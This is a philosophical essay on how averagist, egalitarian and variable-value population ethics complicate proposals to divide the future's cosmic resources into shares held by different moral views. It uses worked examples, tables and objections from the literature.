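# How averagist, egalitarian and rank-weighted moral views put pressure on a future divided into shares

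## Dividing the future into shares, and the assumption it rests on

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, and different numbers of people, exist. Some theories rank a huge population of modestly happy people above a small population of very happy ones, some rank the small population higher, and some judge outcomes mainly by how evenly welfare is distributed. Philosophers have not settled these disputes, and a future civilisation with far more resources than ours may not either.

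One proposal for such a future is a share-based settlement, which does not require waiting for agreement. The holders of each moral view control a fixed share of the available resources and use it as they see fit. A party's territory is the part of the world it controls. The proposal works best if each party can work out the best use of its own territory without considering anyone else's. Total utilitarians, who rank worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, can do this. Average utilitarians, who rank worlds by welfare per person, generally cannot, and neither can egalitarians about welfare or people who weight each person's welfare by their rank from worst off to best off.

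### Two versions of the proposal

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a simple version in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). They suppose that most people hold fairly common-sense moral views, on which a flourishing society of modest size achieves most of the possible value, and that a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy that humanity can reach. *No Easy Eutopia*, the preceding essay in the series, puts the number of galaxies in the affectable universe at 20 billion. If galaxies are roughly alike, the utilitarians give up about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had, while the majority gives up galaxies it never much wanted.

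The case for dividing the future into shares starts from Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt that reflection will bring people to a single view, even with advice from superintelligent AI. They compare people's views to two walkers who leave the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. They also think that on many views nearly all the achievable value lies in a few very specific uses of resources, so a future run entirely according to one view would seem almost worthless to the holders of most others. Majority rule offers little protection, since a majority could ban goods that only a minority prizes, but having their own territory would give a minority some.

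Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025), an online essay, divides the future between two kinds of value that one person can hold at once. Mundane values, such as raising children or being admired by friends, can be fully satisfied at a human scale and concern things near us in space and time. Exotic values, such as maximising total welfare, are better satisfied with every extra star, wherever it is. Nardo would therefore give near resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values, in shells around the Earth. The innermost shell would hold the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty, and the outermost would hold whatever arrangement of matter our fully worked-out values favour. Nardo prefers a division by distance to a division by date, because under a division by date the first holders would eventually have to give up their share.

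Nardo argues that the division is fair because exotic values would get 99% of the cosmos, which is 99% as good for them as all of it, and mundane values would get the remaining 1%, which is also 99% as good for them as all of it. Neither side would make an unreasonable sacrifice. Nardo puts the chance of this happening at only about 5%, by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of value have comparable influence when the division happens (50%), that they still want different resources by then (45%), and that the division lasts (30%).

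A footnote in the essay works the bargain out. Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the share of distant resources that does. The two sides' utilities are:

U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U(exotic) = x + 100y

An even split of everything gives each side 50.5. Giving all the near resources to mundane values and all the distant ones to exotic values (x = 0, y = 1) gives each side 100, a gain of 49.5. Two standard bargaining solutions lead to this division. Nash's maximises the product of the two gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

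The arithmetic is right, but the formulas make the large assumption that each side's utility depends only on the resources that side holds. The mundane side's utility stays the same however the exotic side uses its galaxies, and the exotic side's utility stays the same however people live on Earth. Few moral views fit this assumption. Even a total utilitarian counts the welfare of people in the Milky Way. So the formulas need defending, and how much defence they need varies greatly between views.

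### Resource-compatible views and linear views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views *resource-compatible* when the same resources can be used to satisfy both almost fully, even if the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. The Milky Way split is an example, if the resources are taken to be all the galaxies. A hybrid good could also satisfy both views. Hedonists value only bliss and some of their opponents value mainly wisdom, so the two camps might build one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Nardo uses the term more narrowly, for the premise that mundane and exotic values will continue to favor different things.

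How much value a view can get from a share depends on how value grows with resources. A view is *linear in resources* when the most value it can get from resources grows in proportion to them, so that twice the galaxies allow twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard case, at least at large scales. A bounded view has a ceiling on value that no world can exceed, and if the ceiling is low, a single galaxy may be enough to get close to it. A linear view and a view with a low ceiling can therefore divide the cosmos with little loss to either, because the second needs only a small share.

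Moorhouse and MacAskill think large mutual gains from trade between two linear views are unlikely, because each view has its own very specific best use of a galaxy and a compromise would probably serve neither. In their example, Annie and Bob both prize worship but worship different deities. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, has more to gain from a deal with either of them than they have from a deal with each other. With equal shares, two linear views each end up with about half of what they could have had. The guarantee against losing everything still has some value, but the settlement doesn't bring either view near its best future.

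Some people also recommend proportional shares to a single person who is unsure what is right. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start with a donor, Jane, torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it natural for her to split her fortune in proportion to her confidence in each theory. They add that part of the appeal comes from a special feature of the case, which is that soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming.

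Without that feature, the split can go badly wrong. In their case *Mining Safari*, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which the animals count the same, and Shelly Kagan's, on which (for the sake of the example) a canary's life counts a quarter as much as a giraffe's. Using all the bricks to block the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft instead scores 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's, and doing nothing scores 16 and 8. Dividing the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills every animal, which scores 0 on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the proportional rule ignores how the recommendations combine into one outcome.

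Distance prevents this kind of physical interference, since parties in different galaxies cannot flood each other's mineshafts. But a moral theory can also make the value of what happens in one place depend on what happens in another, and distance does not remove that dependence.

### Axiology, separability, additivity

An axiology is a ranking of whole outcomes from better to worse. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a population by how many people live at each level of lifetime welfare. Write X(w) for the number of people in population X at welfare level w. Total utilitarianism then ranks populations by

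V(X) = Σ X(w) · w

with the sum running over all welfare levels. For two populations X and Z, X + Z is the population that contains everyone in both.

An axiology is *separable* if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y. People who exist at the same welfare level in both outcomes do not affect which outcome is better. If Z is everyone in the Andromeda galaxy and our choice does not affect them, then under a separable axiology we can choose between X and Y as though Andromeda were empty.

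An axiology is *additive* if some function f of individual welfare lets us rank populations by

V(X) = Σ X(w) · f(w)

so that each life contributes its own amount and the value of the world is the sum. Total utilitarianism is the case f(w) = w. Other choices of f give, for instance, extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Additivity guarantees separability, because V(X + Z) = V(X) + V(Z). Z's contribution appears on both sides of any comparison between X + Z and Y + Z, and cancels.

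A separable ranking need not be additive. An additive ranking must compare every pair of populations and let enough repetitions of a small improvement outweigh a single large loss, and a separable ranking can fail either condition. For example, a ranking that gives the worst off absolute priority can be separable, but it has no additive formula of this kind because no number of gains higher up outweighs a loss at the bottom. Tarsney and Thomas treat the two properties as more or less equivalent for the views they study, and the difference does not matter for most purposes here.

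"Separable" is also used in a different sense. In *No Easy Eutopia*, only linear views count as separable, meaning that each parcel of resources contributes independently to the value of the world. A footnote in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of the series, adds that views on which value grows faster or slower than resources violate separability. These claims are about amounts of value. Suppose someone measures the value of a world by a curve that always rises with total welfare but flattens towards a ceiling. On this measure, a new galaxy of happy people adds less value the more welfare there already is, so the parcels do not contribute independently. But because the curve always rises, this person ranks any two known outcomes exactly as a total utilitarian does, and their view is separable in Tarsney and Thomas's sense. The two views differ over gambles. Separability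 here means the property of rankings, because only the ranking matters to a party deciding between known uses of its territory.

### The example menu

We can compute what each view implies in a small example. Two territories, A and B, each have one unit of resources. The party holding each territory can put its unit to one of three uses.

| Use | People (billions) | Welfare of each | Total welfare (billions) |
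|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 100 | 10 | 1000 |
| Middling | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Few | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The menu and its numbers are invented for illustration. They assume that welfare can be measured on a scale with a meaningful zero and compared between people and between territories. Both assumptions are controversial, but the formulas above need them too.

A total utilitarian with one unit chooses *many*, which narrowly beats *middling* and easily beats *few*. The next table gives the whole world's total welfare, in billions, for every pair of choices.

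| | B: many | B: middling | B: few |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: many** | 2000 | 1900 | 1100 |
| **A: middling** | 1900 | 1800 | 1000 |
| **A: few** | 1100 | 1000 | 200 |

### Concern and dependence

Suppose total utilitarians hold territory B. In every row of the table, *many* is their best choice and beats *middling* by 100, so they don't need to know what A has done.

B's total utilitarians still care what happens in A, however. If A's owners choose *few*, the world is 900 worse than with *many*, and B's total utilitarians have as much reason to regret that as a mistake of the same size at home. They might be willing to pay A's owners to switch. Every impartial view includes this *concern for other territories*, because impartial views count people wherever they live.

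*Dependence on other territories* is the stronger condition that what is best at home changes with conditions elsewhere. Let a be the population elsewhere and b the population at home. On an additive axiology, V(a + b) = V(a) + V(b), so the b that maximizes V(b) also maximizes the value of the whole, whatever a is. Separability gives the same result even without additivity. On a non-separable axiology, the best b can change with a, though it need not do so for every set of options.

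A made-up view that values variety illustrates this dependence. It adds up the welfare in both territories, but counts the second territory's welfare at half if both use their resources the same way. If A has chosen *many*, *middling* is best in B, because it yields 1900 while *many* yields 1000 + 500 = 1500. If A has chosen *middling*, *many* is best in B, because it yields 1900 while *middling* yields 1350. People in B who hold this view therefore can't decide how to use their territory until they know what A is doing, and their plan becomes the wrong one if A changes course.

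A division can be wasteful when each party cares about what the others do, even if its own best choice doesn't depend on what they do. In *Procreation*, a second case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. One charity would lead to two extra births and another would prevent two. If she gives half her money to each, the effects cancel and the money is wasted, although both theories agree that malaria nets would have been better than nothing. Even so, neither side is in doubt about its best move. The utilitarian half of Jane, for example, prefers the fertility charity whatever the anti-natalist half does. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses similar reasoning against futures in which individuals have total control over their own resources, because people who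 act separately will underfund the goods they all value. This is a drawback of dividing the world, but it doesn't change each party's judgement about its own territory.

A reader's strongest objection to Nardo is of the same kind. Some people think wild nature is full of suffering, and others would find a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture, so the reader concluded that no division of the universe satisfies both. Nardo answered that compatibility is a claim about the values people actually hold, that people horrified by wild nature mostly care about scale and so about distant resources, and that disputes over a single site, such as the Temple Mount, are a more common problem. Whoever is right, the dispute is about concern, because someone who hates the wild nature in her neighbour's territory learns nothing from that about how to run her own.

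Nardo comes closer to dependence when discussing comparative values, such as status and relative wealth. A person who wants to outrank a rival has a reason to grab distant galaxies they would otherwise ignore. Nardo replies that status goes with what is scarce and expensive, while distant galaxies are cheap. Nardo adds that a race for rank wastes both sides' resources without changing the order, so they would do well to call it off. Both replies are reasonable about status, but neither carries over to a moral view that compares people across borders. Someone who holds such a view is not trying to beat anyone, so there is no race to call off, and the price of a galaxy is irrelevant.

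Nardo also proposes firewalls that stop information flowing from the outer shells to the inner ones, so that people on Earth can go on finding meaning in ordinary life. Firewalls might well do that, but they cannot make a non-separable view separable, because a ranking of whole worlds depends on what happens in them, whether or not people on Earth learn of it. The best use of a variety-lover's territory would still depend on A's choice, but behind a firewall she could not find out which use was best.

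## Average welfare: how another territory's population changes the result

Average utilitarianism has the same kind of dependence as the made-up view about variety, and some people really hold it. It ranks worlds by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in them:

V(X) = Σ X(w) · w / |X|

Here |X| is the number of people in X, so the value of a world is its total welfare divided by its population. The view has never been popular. Tarsney and Thomas name three defenders: the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the economist John Harsanyi, and Michael Pressman. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), Pressman admits that nearly everyone in the field rejects the view as absurd, but says every rival seems to have implications that are hard to accept too.

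### Why rank worlds by their average

Averagism's main attraction is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit raised against total utilitarianism. Greaves states it in *Population axiology* as the claim that for any state of affairs, there is a better one in which nobody has a life that is more than barely worth living. A total utilitarian has to accept this. For example, a billion people at welfare 100 have a total of 100 billion, and slightly more than a trillion people at welfare 0.1 have a larger total. On the average view, the first world scores 100 and the second scores 0.1, however many people the second world contains.

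Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, mentions another attraction of averagism, which comes from the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose between worlds without knowing who they will be. A selfish chooser with an equal chance of being each person in a world has an expected welfare equal to that world's average, so she picks the world with the highest average. This depends on her being certain to exist. If she might be any of a fixed number of possible people, most of whom never live, and non-existence counts as zero, her expected welfare is proportional to the total and she chooses as a total utilitarian would. Averagists can reject that second set-up because they don't think non-existence has a welfare level. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, say part of the view's appeal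 is that it never has to compare a life with non-existence.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which removes most of their motivation for averagism. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that opposition to the conclusion rests on a bare intuition that several factors may have distorted. *Population Ethics*, an online survey article, lists some candidates: people have a poor feel for very large numbers, forget that a life barely worth living is a good life, and picture themselves as members of the populations they are comparing.

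### What one territory does to the average

Suppose N people elsewhere have average welfare c, and a party adds n people at welfare w. The new average is (Nc + nw)/(N + n), and subtracting the old one gives the effect of the addition:

(Nc + nw)/(N + n) − c = n(w − c)/(N + n)

The addition helps if w is above c and hurts if w is below it, whether or not the new lives are good for the people who live them. As n grows, the effect approaches w − c but never passes it. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, 10 billion people live at welfare 1. Raising them all to 2 adds 1 to the average, whereas creating new people at 1.5 adds less than 0.5, however many there are.

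The next table gives the average welfare of the whole world for every pair of choices in the example menu.

| | B: many | B: middling | B: few |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: many** | 10 | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| **A: middling** | 14.6 | 30 | 32.3 |
| **A: few** | 10.9 | 32.3 | 100 |

Suppose averagists hold territory A. If B has chosen *many*, their best choice is *middling*, which brings the world average to 14.6. The billion ecstatic people in *few* would be better off than the people in *middling*, but they are too few to have much effect on an average that already includes 100 billion people at welfare 10. By the formula, *few* adds 1 × 90/101, or 0.9, while *middling* adds 30 × 20/130, or 4.6. If B has chosen *middling*, the average there is 30, so choosing *middling* in A too would leave the average unchanged, and *few* is better. *Few* is also the best choice if B has chosen *few*.

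*Many* is never the best choice for A in this table, but it would be if B's 100 billion people lived at welfare −10, in lives worse than nothing. *Many* in A would then bring the world average up to 0, *middling* would bring it to −0.8 and *few* only to −8.9. Any of the three uses of A can therefore be the best one, depending on B, so an averagist who fixes a plan for A in advance can't be sure it will stay a good one. If they pick *few* in the hope that B will do the same, but B picks *many*, the world average is 10.9, when *middling* in A would have made it 14.6.

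B's choice can also matter much more to A's averagists than their own does. The table is symmetric, so neither territory has more influence in general, but a territory with many people strongly affects the average. Once B has chosen *many*, A's three options differ by only 4.6 points, and none raises the world average above 14.6. If B changed to *few*, A could raise it to 100. Two averagist parties would agree, because both want *few* everywhere, but a total utilitarian in B will choose *many* whatever A does.

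Giving the averagists a larger share helps less than it did in Nardo's bargain, where 99% of the cosmos counted as 99% as good as all of it. Suppose averagists have 99% of the resources, total utilitarians have the remaining 1%, and the menu scales with resources. For every unit of resources in the world, the averagists can then support 0.99 billion people at welfare 100, while the total utilitarians support 1 billion at welfare 10. The world average is 54.8. The averagists lose almost half of what they could have had, because more than half of everyone alive lives on the total utilitarians' 1% of the resources. With 90% of the resources, the averagists can't do better than 24.6.

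### What averagists want from their neighbours

Say A has chosen *middling* and B has chosen *many*, so the average is 14.6. A's averagists would like B to have fewer, happier people. If B switched to *middling*, the average would rise to 30. Failing that, they would like B to leave out some of the lives below the average. If B supported only 50 billion people at welfare 10 and left the rest of its resources idle, the average would be 17.5. To a total utilitarian this is a waste, because it gives up 50 billion good lives and nobody gains.

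Averagists do not always favour small populations, however. If B could add 20 billion people at welfare 20 to the 100 billion it already has, the average would rise to 15.3, and A's averagists would welcome them even though they would be less happy than A's own people. If B had chosen *few*, the world average would be 32.3, and adding the same 20 billion people would lower it to 27.5. So an averagist in A needs to know what B is doing before she can tell a third territory, C, whether to add such people. She may also have reason to pay B to change its choice.

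### Killing, extinction and bad lives

Averagism seems to imply that we should get rid of anyone whose welfare is below the average, since this would raise the average. The same reasoning then seems to apply to the new average, and Wolff points out that repeating the process would leave only a small group of ecstatically happy people. If this were right, averagists in A would have an alarming reason to get rid of people in B whose welfare is below the average.

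Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, shows that only some versions of average utilitarianism require killing people with below-average happiness. One version takes the average across the people alive at each moment and adds these averages up over time. In a world where nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man enjoys 900, this version requires killing the man, because his death raises the average at every later moment. Another version adds up the happiness in each life and averages over all the lives that are ever lived. Killing the man lowers this average, because his life still counts but contains less happiness. The formula above uses lifetime welfare, so averagists of that kind want the people of B to live longer and better, although they would have preferred that many of them had never been born.

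The lifetime version has a different problem, which Hurka illustrates with a change of climate. In his example, past lives averaged 100,000 units of happiness, but winter has disappeared and future lives will contain only 90,000. The best lives today contain 1,000 units on this scale, so the future lives would still be wonderful, but each would lower the average. The theory therefore implies that everyone should stop having children and let humanity die out. In a divided future, this would apply to every territory, including those whose owners want as many descendants as possible.

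Another objection is that averagism implies Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist's Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. In an example from *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023), ten people live at welfare 10. Adding one person at −1 makes the average 9, while adding two people at 1 makes it 8.5, so averagists must prefer adding the person at −1. The same can happen between territories. Suppose A and B have both chosen *few*, and a third territory can hold either 100 billion people at welfare 10 or a billion people at −50. The first option would lower the average from 100 to 11.8, and the second would lower it to 50. If those were the only options, averagists in A would want the third territory to hold the billion people at −50.

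Gustafsson and Spears describe a reply open to averagists, which is to deny that negative welfare makes sense. Negative welfare is welfare below the neutral level, and one natural idea is that the neutral level is the welfare of someone who doesn't exist. But people who don't exist plausibly have no welfare at all, and averagists never need to compare existing with not existing. The averagist formula does work without a zero point, since only the difference between w and c matters, but the reply doesn't make the third territory's choice any easier to accept. The billion people would suffer just as much, and most of us would still think their lives worse to create than the 100 billion decent ones, whether or not we call their welfare negative.

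Greaves shows that, like averagism, critical-level views imply the Sadistic Conclusion. On these views, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed positive level. She also describes proofs that no axiology can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find compelling. These results weaken the case for rejecting averagism over this one implication, but they don't make the implication more attractive.

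*Population Ethics* adds two cases that raise the same problem at extreme population sizes. In one, a single person suffers excruciatingly, and on the average view we improve matters by creating a million more people who suffer very slightly less. In the other, one extremely happy person is better on the average view than ten billion people who are almost as happy. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* dismisses such objections because they rely on situations no actual polity could face. That reply is fair for someone choosing tax policy, but much weaker when the parties are deciding how many people will live in whole galaxies, because they could actually choose between 200 billion people and 2 billion. Gustafsson and Spears point out that total utilitarians also face a version of the one-person case if that person has more welfare than everyone else combined.

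### Variable-value views

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the thought that population growth matters more when there are few people than when there are many. Yew-Kwang Ng discussed the same kind of view in 1989 under the name "Theory X". The simplest version multiplies average welfare by a function of population size:

V(X) = (average welfare of X) · g(|X|)

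The function g always rises, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. When the population is small, g is almost a straight line through zero, so V is nearly proportional to total welfare. When the population is very large, g is almost flat, so V ranks worlds almost as averagism does. The ceiling lets V avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a world of people at welfare 0.1 can never be worth more than 0.1 times the ceiling.

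A convenient choice is g(N) = N/(N + k), where k is the population size at which g reaches half its ceiling. The value of a world is then its total welfare divided by (N + k). This is close to average welfare when k is tiny, and it ranks worlds almost exactly by total welfare when k is huge. The next table gives the best choice in A on this view for four values of k.

| k | If B chose many | If B chose middling | If B chose few |
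|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | middling | few | few |
| 100 billion | middling | middling | middling |
| 1,000 billion | middling | middling | many |
| 10,000 billion | many | many | many |

With k at 1 billion, A should do what the averagist does. With k at 10,000 billion, A should do what the total utilitarian does and can ignore B. With k at 1,000 billion, A's plan depends on B, but not in the way the averagist's does. If B is nearly empty, A's owners want a large population, because extra lives are still worth a lot. If B already has 100 billion people, they narrowly prefer fewer, happier lives (1.68 against 1.67). With k at 100 billion, *middling* is the best option on this menu whatever B does, but with other menus A's choice would depend on B again.

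Variable-value views keep some of averagism's defects. Greaves notes that they imply the Sadistic Conclusion and conflict with the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes the world worse. One repair gives additional good lives diminishing value as their number grows but counts every bad life in full. *Population Ethics* explains that multiplying the happy and the miserable in the same proportion can then turn a good population into a bad one. This would be awkward for a settlement, because enough territories that are each good on their own, with many happy people and a few miserable ones, would add up to a bad world. Hudson (1987), in *The Diminishing Marginal Value of Happy People*, concluded that Hurka's compromise was no improvement on either of the views it was meant to combine.

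Choosing k is also difficult. On the function above, adding a life at welfare w improves the world exactly when w is greater than the existing average times N/(N + k). For adding someone with a tenth of the average welfare to be an improvement, k must be more than nine times the existing population. With k that large, g is still close to a straight line at the present population size, and the view is close to total utilitarianism for any choice on that scale. Stefansson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, applies this sort of reasoning to two leading variable-value views. Given plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time, even a very weak version of Mere Addition makes both nearly totalist, so they have implications that opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion should dislike. Holders of a variable-value view can mostly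 ignore their neighbours if k is large, but they then lose much of what made the view attractive. If k is small, they depend on their neighbours about as much as averagists do.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Jeff McMahan pointed out in 1981 that on the average view, whether we should have a child can depend on how well off people were in the distant past. Parfit's 1984 version uses the ancient Egyptians, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 50. If the average over everyone else who ever lives is 49, the child improves the world. If archaeologists found that the ancient Egyptians had been so happy that the average was 51, the same child would make the world worse, although the discovery has nothing to do with the couple or the child.

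Tarsney and colleagues extend the objection to distant places. They think the welfare of beings in galaxies too far away to reach, or even contact, within a human lifetime is no more relevant to our decision to have a child than the welfare of ancient Egyptians. They allow that some facts outside a family may be relevant. For example, it might be reasonable to care that a child will be much worse off than others in the same community. They object to a theory that makes strangers matter to the decision merely because they exist.

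Gustafsson and Spears reply on the averagist's behalf that the Egyptians' welfare is morally relevant, so a good theory should be sensitive to it. Someone who thinks the point of morality is to make the world's average life as good as possible needs to know how good the other lives are. This reply is consistent, but it concedes the point that matters for a settlement. If the welfare of people in another territory bears on whether we should have children here, we can't run our own territory without considering theirs. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to avoid the objection by averaging only among people born at about the same time and then adding up the averages, and one could try something similar with territories. He accepts that his view still faces the Sadistic Conclusion and doesn't remove all of the Egyptology objection's intuitive force.

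### Not knowing how many others there are

So far A's owners have known what B was doing. When they don't, the average view has strange results. The usual rule for acting under uncertainty is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and maximise the sum. Suppose A's averagists know only that B chose either *many* or *few*. If B chose *many*, A's best choice is *middling*, by 14.6 to 10.9. If B chose *few*, A's best choice is *few*, by 100 to 32.3. The second gap is so much larger that A should choose *few* as soon as the probability that B chose *few* is above about 5%, even if A's averagists think B very probably chose *many*.

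Tarsney gives an extreme example of this. A conservative estimate of the number of beings with welfare who have ever lived on Earth, counting only mammals, is 6.6 × 10^18, so one unit of welfare for one of them changes the average by less than 10^−18. But if solipsism is true, and only I exist while other people are figments of my imagination, a unit of welfare for me raises the average by a whole unit.

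Tarsney's example is Ava, an averagist who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand other people. If other people are real, she assumes there are 10^18 of them, so the generous option has an expected value of about 10^6/10^18, or 10^−12. The selfish option raises average welfare by almost nothing if other people exist, but by 1 if they don't, so its expected value is about 10^−9, a thousand times more. On her view, Ava should therefore be selfish unless her probability for solipsism is below about 10^−12. A probability of one in a billion is not hard to justify. Tarsney suggests giving at least 10% to the world being fundamentally different from how it seems, and at least a tenth of that to the alternatives that philosophers have already thought of. Solipsism is one of these, and there are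 not millions of others equally plausible.

This problem is less severe for variable-value views. With the function g above and k at 1 billion, they imply that a person in Ava's position should be generous. But if she thinks there are 10^22 others and could give only a thousand units in all, they imply that she should again be selfish, and they give her own interests at least 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's.

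Ignoring tiny probabilities, the obvious reply, creates problems of its own and doesn't solve the general problem, because small populations needn't be improbable. Tarsney describes an averagist who assigns a 1% probability to a future in which 10^20 beings ever live and 99% to one with 10^50. An improvement of the same size raises the average 10^30 times more in the smaller population, so even after allowing for the probabilities, she should plan almost entirely for the 1% case. Other versions of averagism soften the problem. For example, averaging over only present and future people leaves out the huge number of past animals, but it doesn't help when the uncertainty is about how many people there will be.

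Uncertainty can also lead averagists to choose against the interests of the people they are deciding for. Gustafsson and Spears construct a case with two people, Ann and Bob, and two equally likely states. Ann exists only in state 1, where her welfare is 1 whatever anyone does. We can imagine that Bob lives in A and Ann in B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan P** | Ann 1, Bob 1 (average 1) | Bob 7 (average 7) | 4 |
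| **Plan Q** | Ann 1, Bob 9 (average 5) | Bob 1 (average 1) | 3 |

Plan Q is better for Bob than plan P, since Q gives him an even chance of 9 or 1 and P gives him an even chance of 7 or 1. Ann fares the same under both. Yet the expected average is higher under P, because Bob's good outcome under P comes when he is alone, while his good outcome under Q comes when Ann exists, so only half of it counts towards the average. The case involves no negative welfare and no changes in Ann's life, so neither of the earlier averagist replies applies. In a settlement, A's averagist government might therefore choose a worse prospect for all its own people only because nobody yet knows whether B will have any people.

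One way out is to stop maximising the expected average. Teruji Thomas has suggested ranking gambles by expected total welfare divided by expected population instead. In the example with B uncertain, A should then choose *few* only if the probability that B chose *few* is above about 92%, compared with 5% under the usual rule. Thomas's rule also avoids Ava's problem, but Tarsney shows that it can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose two states are equally likely. One lottery yields one person at welfare 10 in the first state and nine people at 20 in the second. Another yields nine people at 11 in the first state and one person at 21 in the second. The second lottery has the higher average in both states, but the rule ranks it below the first, with a score of 12 against 19.

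## Inequality between territories

An averagist cares how many people live in another territory and how well they live, but not how evenly welfare is spread. To her, a world where everyone lives at 55 is as good as one where half the people live at 10 and half at 100. Egalitarians about welfare think the second world is worse. For them, even the Milky Way split that Forethought describes could be a bad outcome if people on one side live much better than people on the other.

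### A penalty for inequality

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) calls people who think inequality is bad in itself telic egalitarians. They would object to inequality even if it didn't cause envy or put some people in the power of others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for some other reason, such as fairness in sharing out goods. Only the telic view ranks outcomes, and Parfit thinks its natural scope is everyone who ever lives, though some egalitarians compare only people who have some connection with each other.

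Hardly anyone cares about equality alone. Parfit compares three outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 150; in the second, half are at 199 and half at 200; in the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would rank the first outcome highest, and a utilitarian would rank it lowest. Most egalitarians would rank it between the other two because they value both equality and welfare, and Parfit calls them pluralists.

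A simple formula for pluralism takes the welfare of a population and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Tarsney and Thomas call views of this shape two-factor egalitarianism, and one measure of inequality they use is the mean absolute difference:

MD(X) = Σ X(v) · X(w) · |v − w| / |X|²

The sum runs over all pairs of welfare levels v and w. MD is the gap we should expect between two people picked at random from the population. If a share p of people live at one level and the remaining share q live at another, the chance of picking one from each group is 2pq, so MD is 2pq times the gap between the levels. The view then has an average version and a total version:

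V(X) = average welfare − a · MD(X)

V(X) = total welfare − a · MD(X) · |X|

The weight a, between 0 and 1/2, sets how much inequality matters. The total version is the average version multiplied by the number of people, so the two rank outcomes the same way when that number is fixed. With a = 0.25, Parfit's three outcomes score 150, 199.4 and 138.1 on the average version. This ranks the second outcome best and the third worst, as most pluralists would.

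The theory does not settle the value of a. Parfit says pluralists have no principled way to weigh equality against welfare, and can only claim that a particular verdict seems right. Two egalitarian parties may therefore disagree about how much a neighbour's wealth matters, and neither can prove the other wrong.

### A gain in A that shrinks because of B

Suppose A has chosen *few*, so a billion people live there at 100, and B has chosen *many*, so 100 billion people live there at 10. A's owners find a way to raise the people there from 100 to 200 without affecting anyone in B. The next table shows how the change scores on the average version with a = 0.25.

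| | A's people at 100 | A's people at 200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 10.89 | 11.88 | +0.99 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.76 | 3.73 | +1.96 |
| Penalty | 0.44 | 0.93 | +0.49 |
| Value of the world | 10.45 | 10.95 | +0.50 |

The average rises by 0.99, but the penalty rises by 0.49, which cancels about half the gain. Nobody in B is worse off. The improvement counts for less only because 100 billion other people live at 10.

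To see how this works in general, let p be A's share of the world's population and q be B's. If everyone in A gains d, the average rises by pd and the mean absolute difference rises by 2pqd. The value of the world therefore rises by

pd · (1 − 2aq)

so the egalitarian counts only the fraction 1 − 2aq of the gain. In the example q is 100/101. With a = 0.25 about half the gain survives, and with a = 0.5 only about 1% does. At a = 0.505 nothing survives, and at a = 0.6 the improvement counts as a loss of 0.19. Tarsney and Thomas keep a below 1/2 for this reason. Above that limit the view can break the Pareto principle, which holds that raising anyone's welfare makes the world better. A weight slightly over 1/2 does no damage in a small world, but the margin vanishes as the share of people who are worse off approaches 100%.

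If B's people lived at 300 instead of 10, the same improvement in A would narrow the gap between the territories. The penalty would fall by 0.49, and the value of the world would rise by 1.48, about three times as much as when B's people live at 10. So A's egalitarians can't tell how much the improvement is worth without knowing how well off B's people are.

This can also change what A's owners should do. Suppose half of A's people live at 100 and half at 20, and A's owners can either give each person in the first half 10 more units or give each person in the second half 8 more. If everyone in B lives at 10, both halves of A are among the world's best off. Each gain then counts at about half its size, so A's owners should choose the larger gain, for the people at 100. If everyone in B lives at 50, the people at 20 are among the world's worst off. Their gain of 8 counts as about 12 and the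 other half's gain of 10 counts as about 5, so A's owners should help the people at 20.

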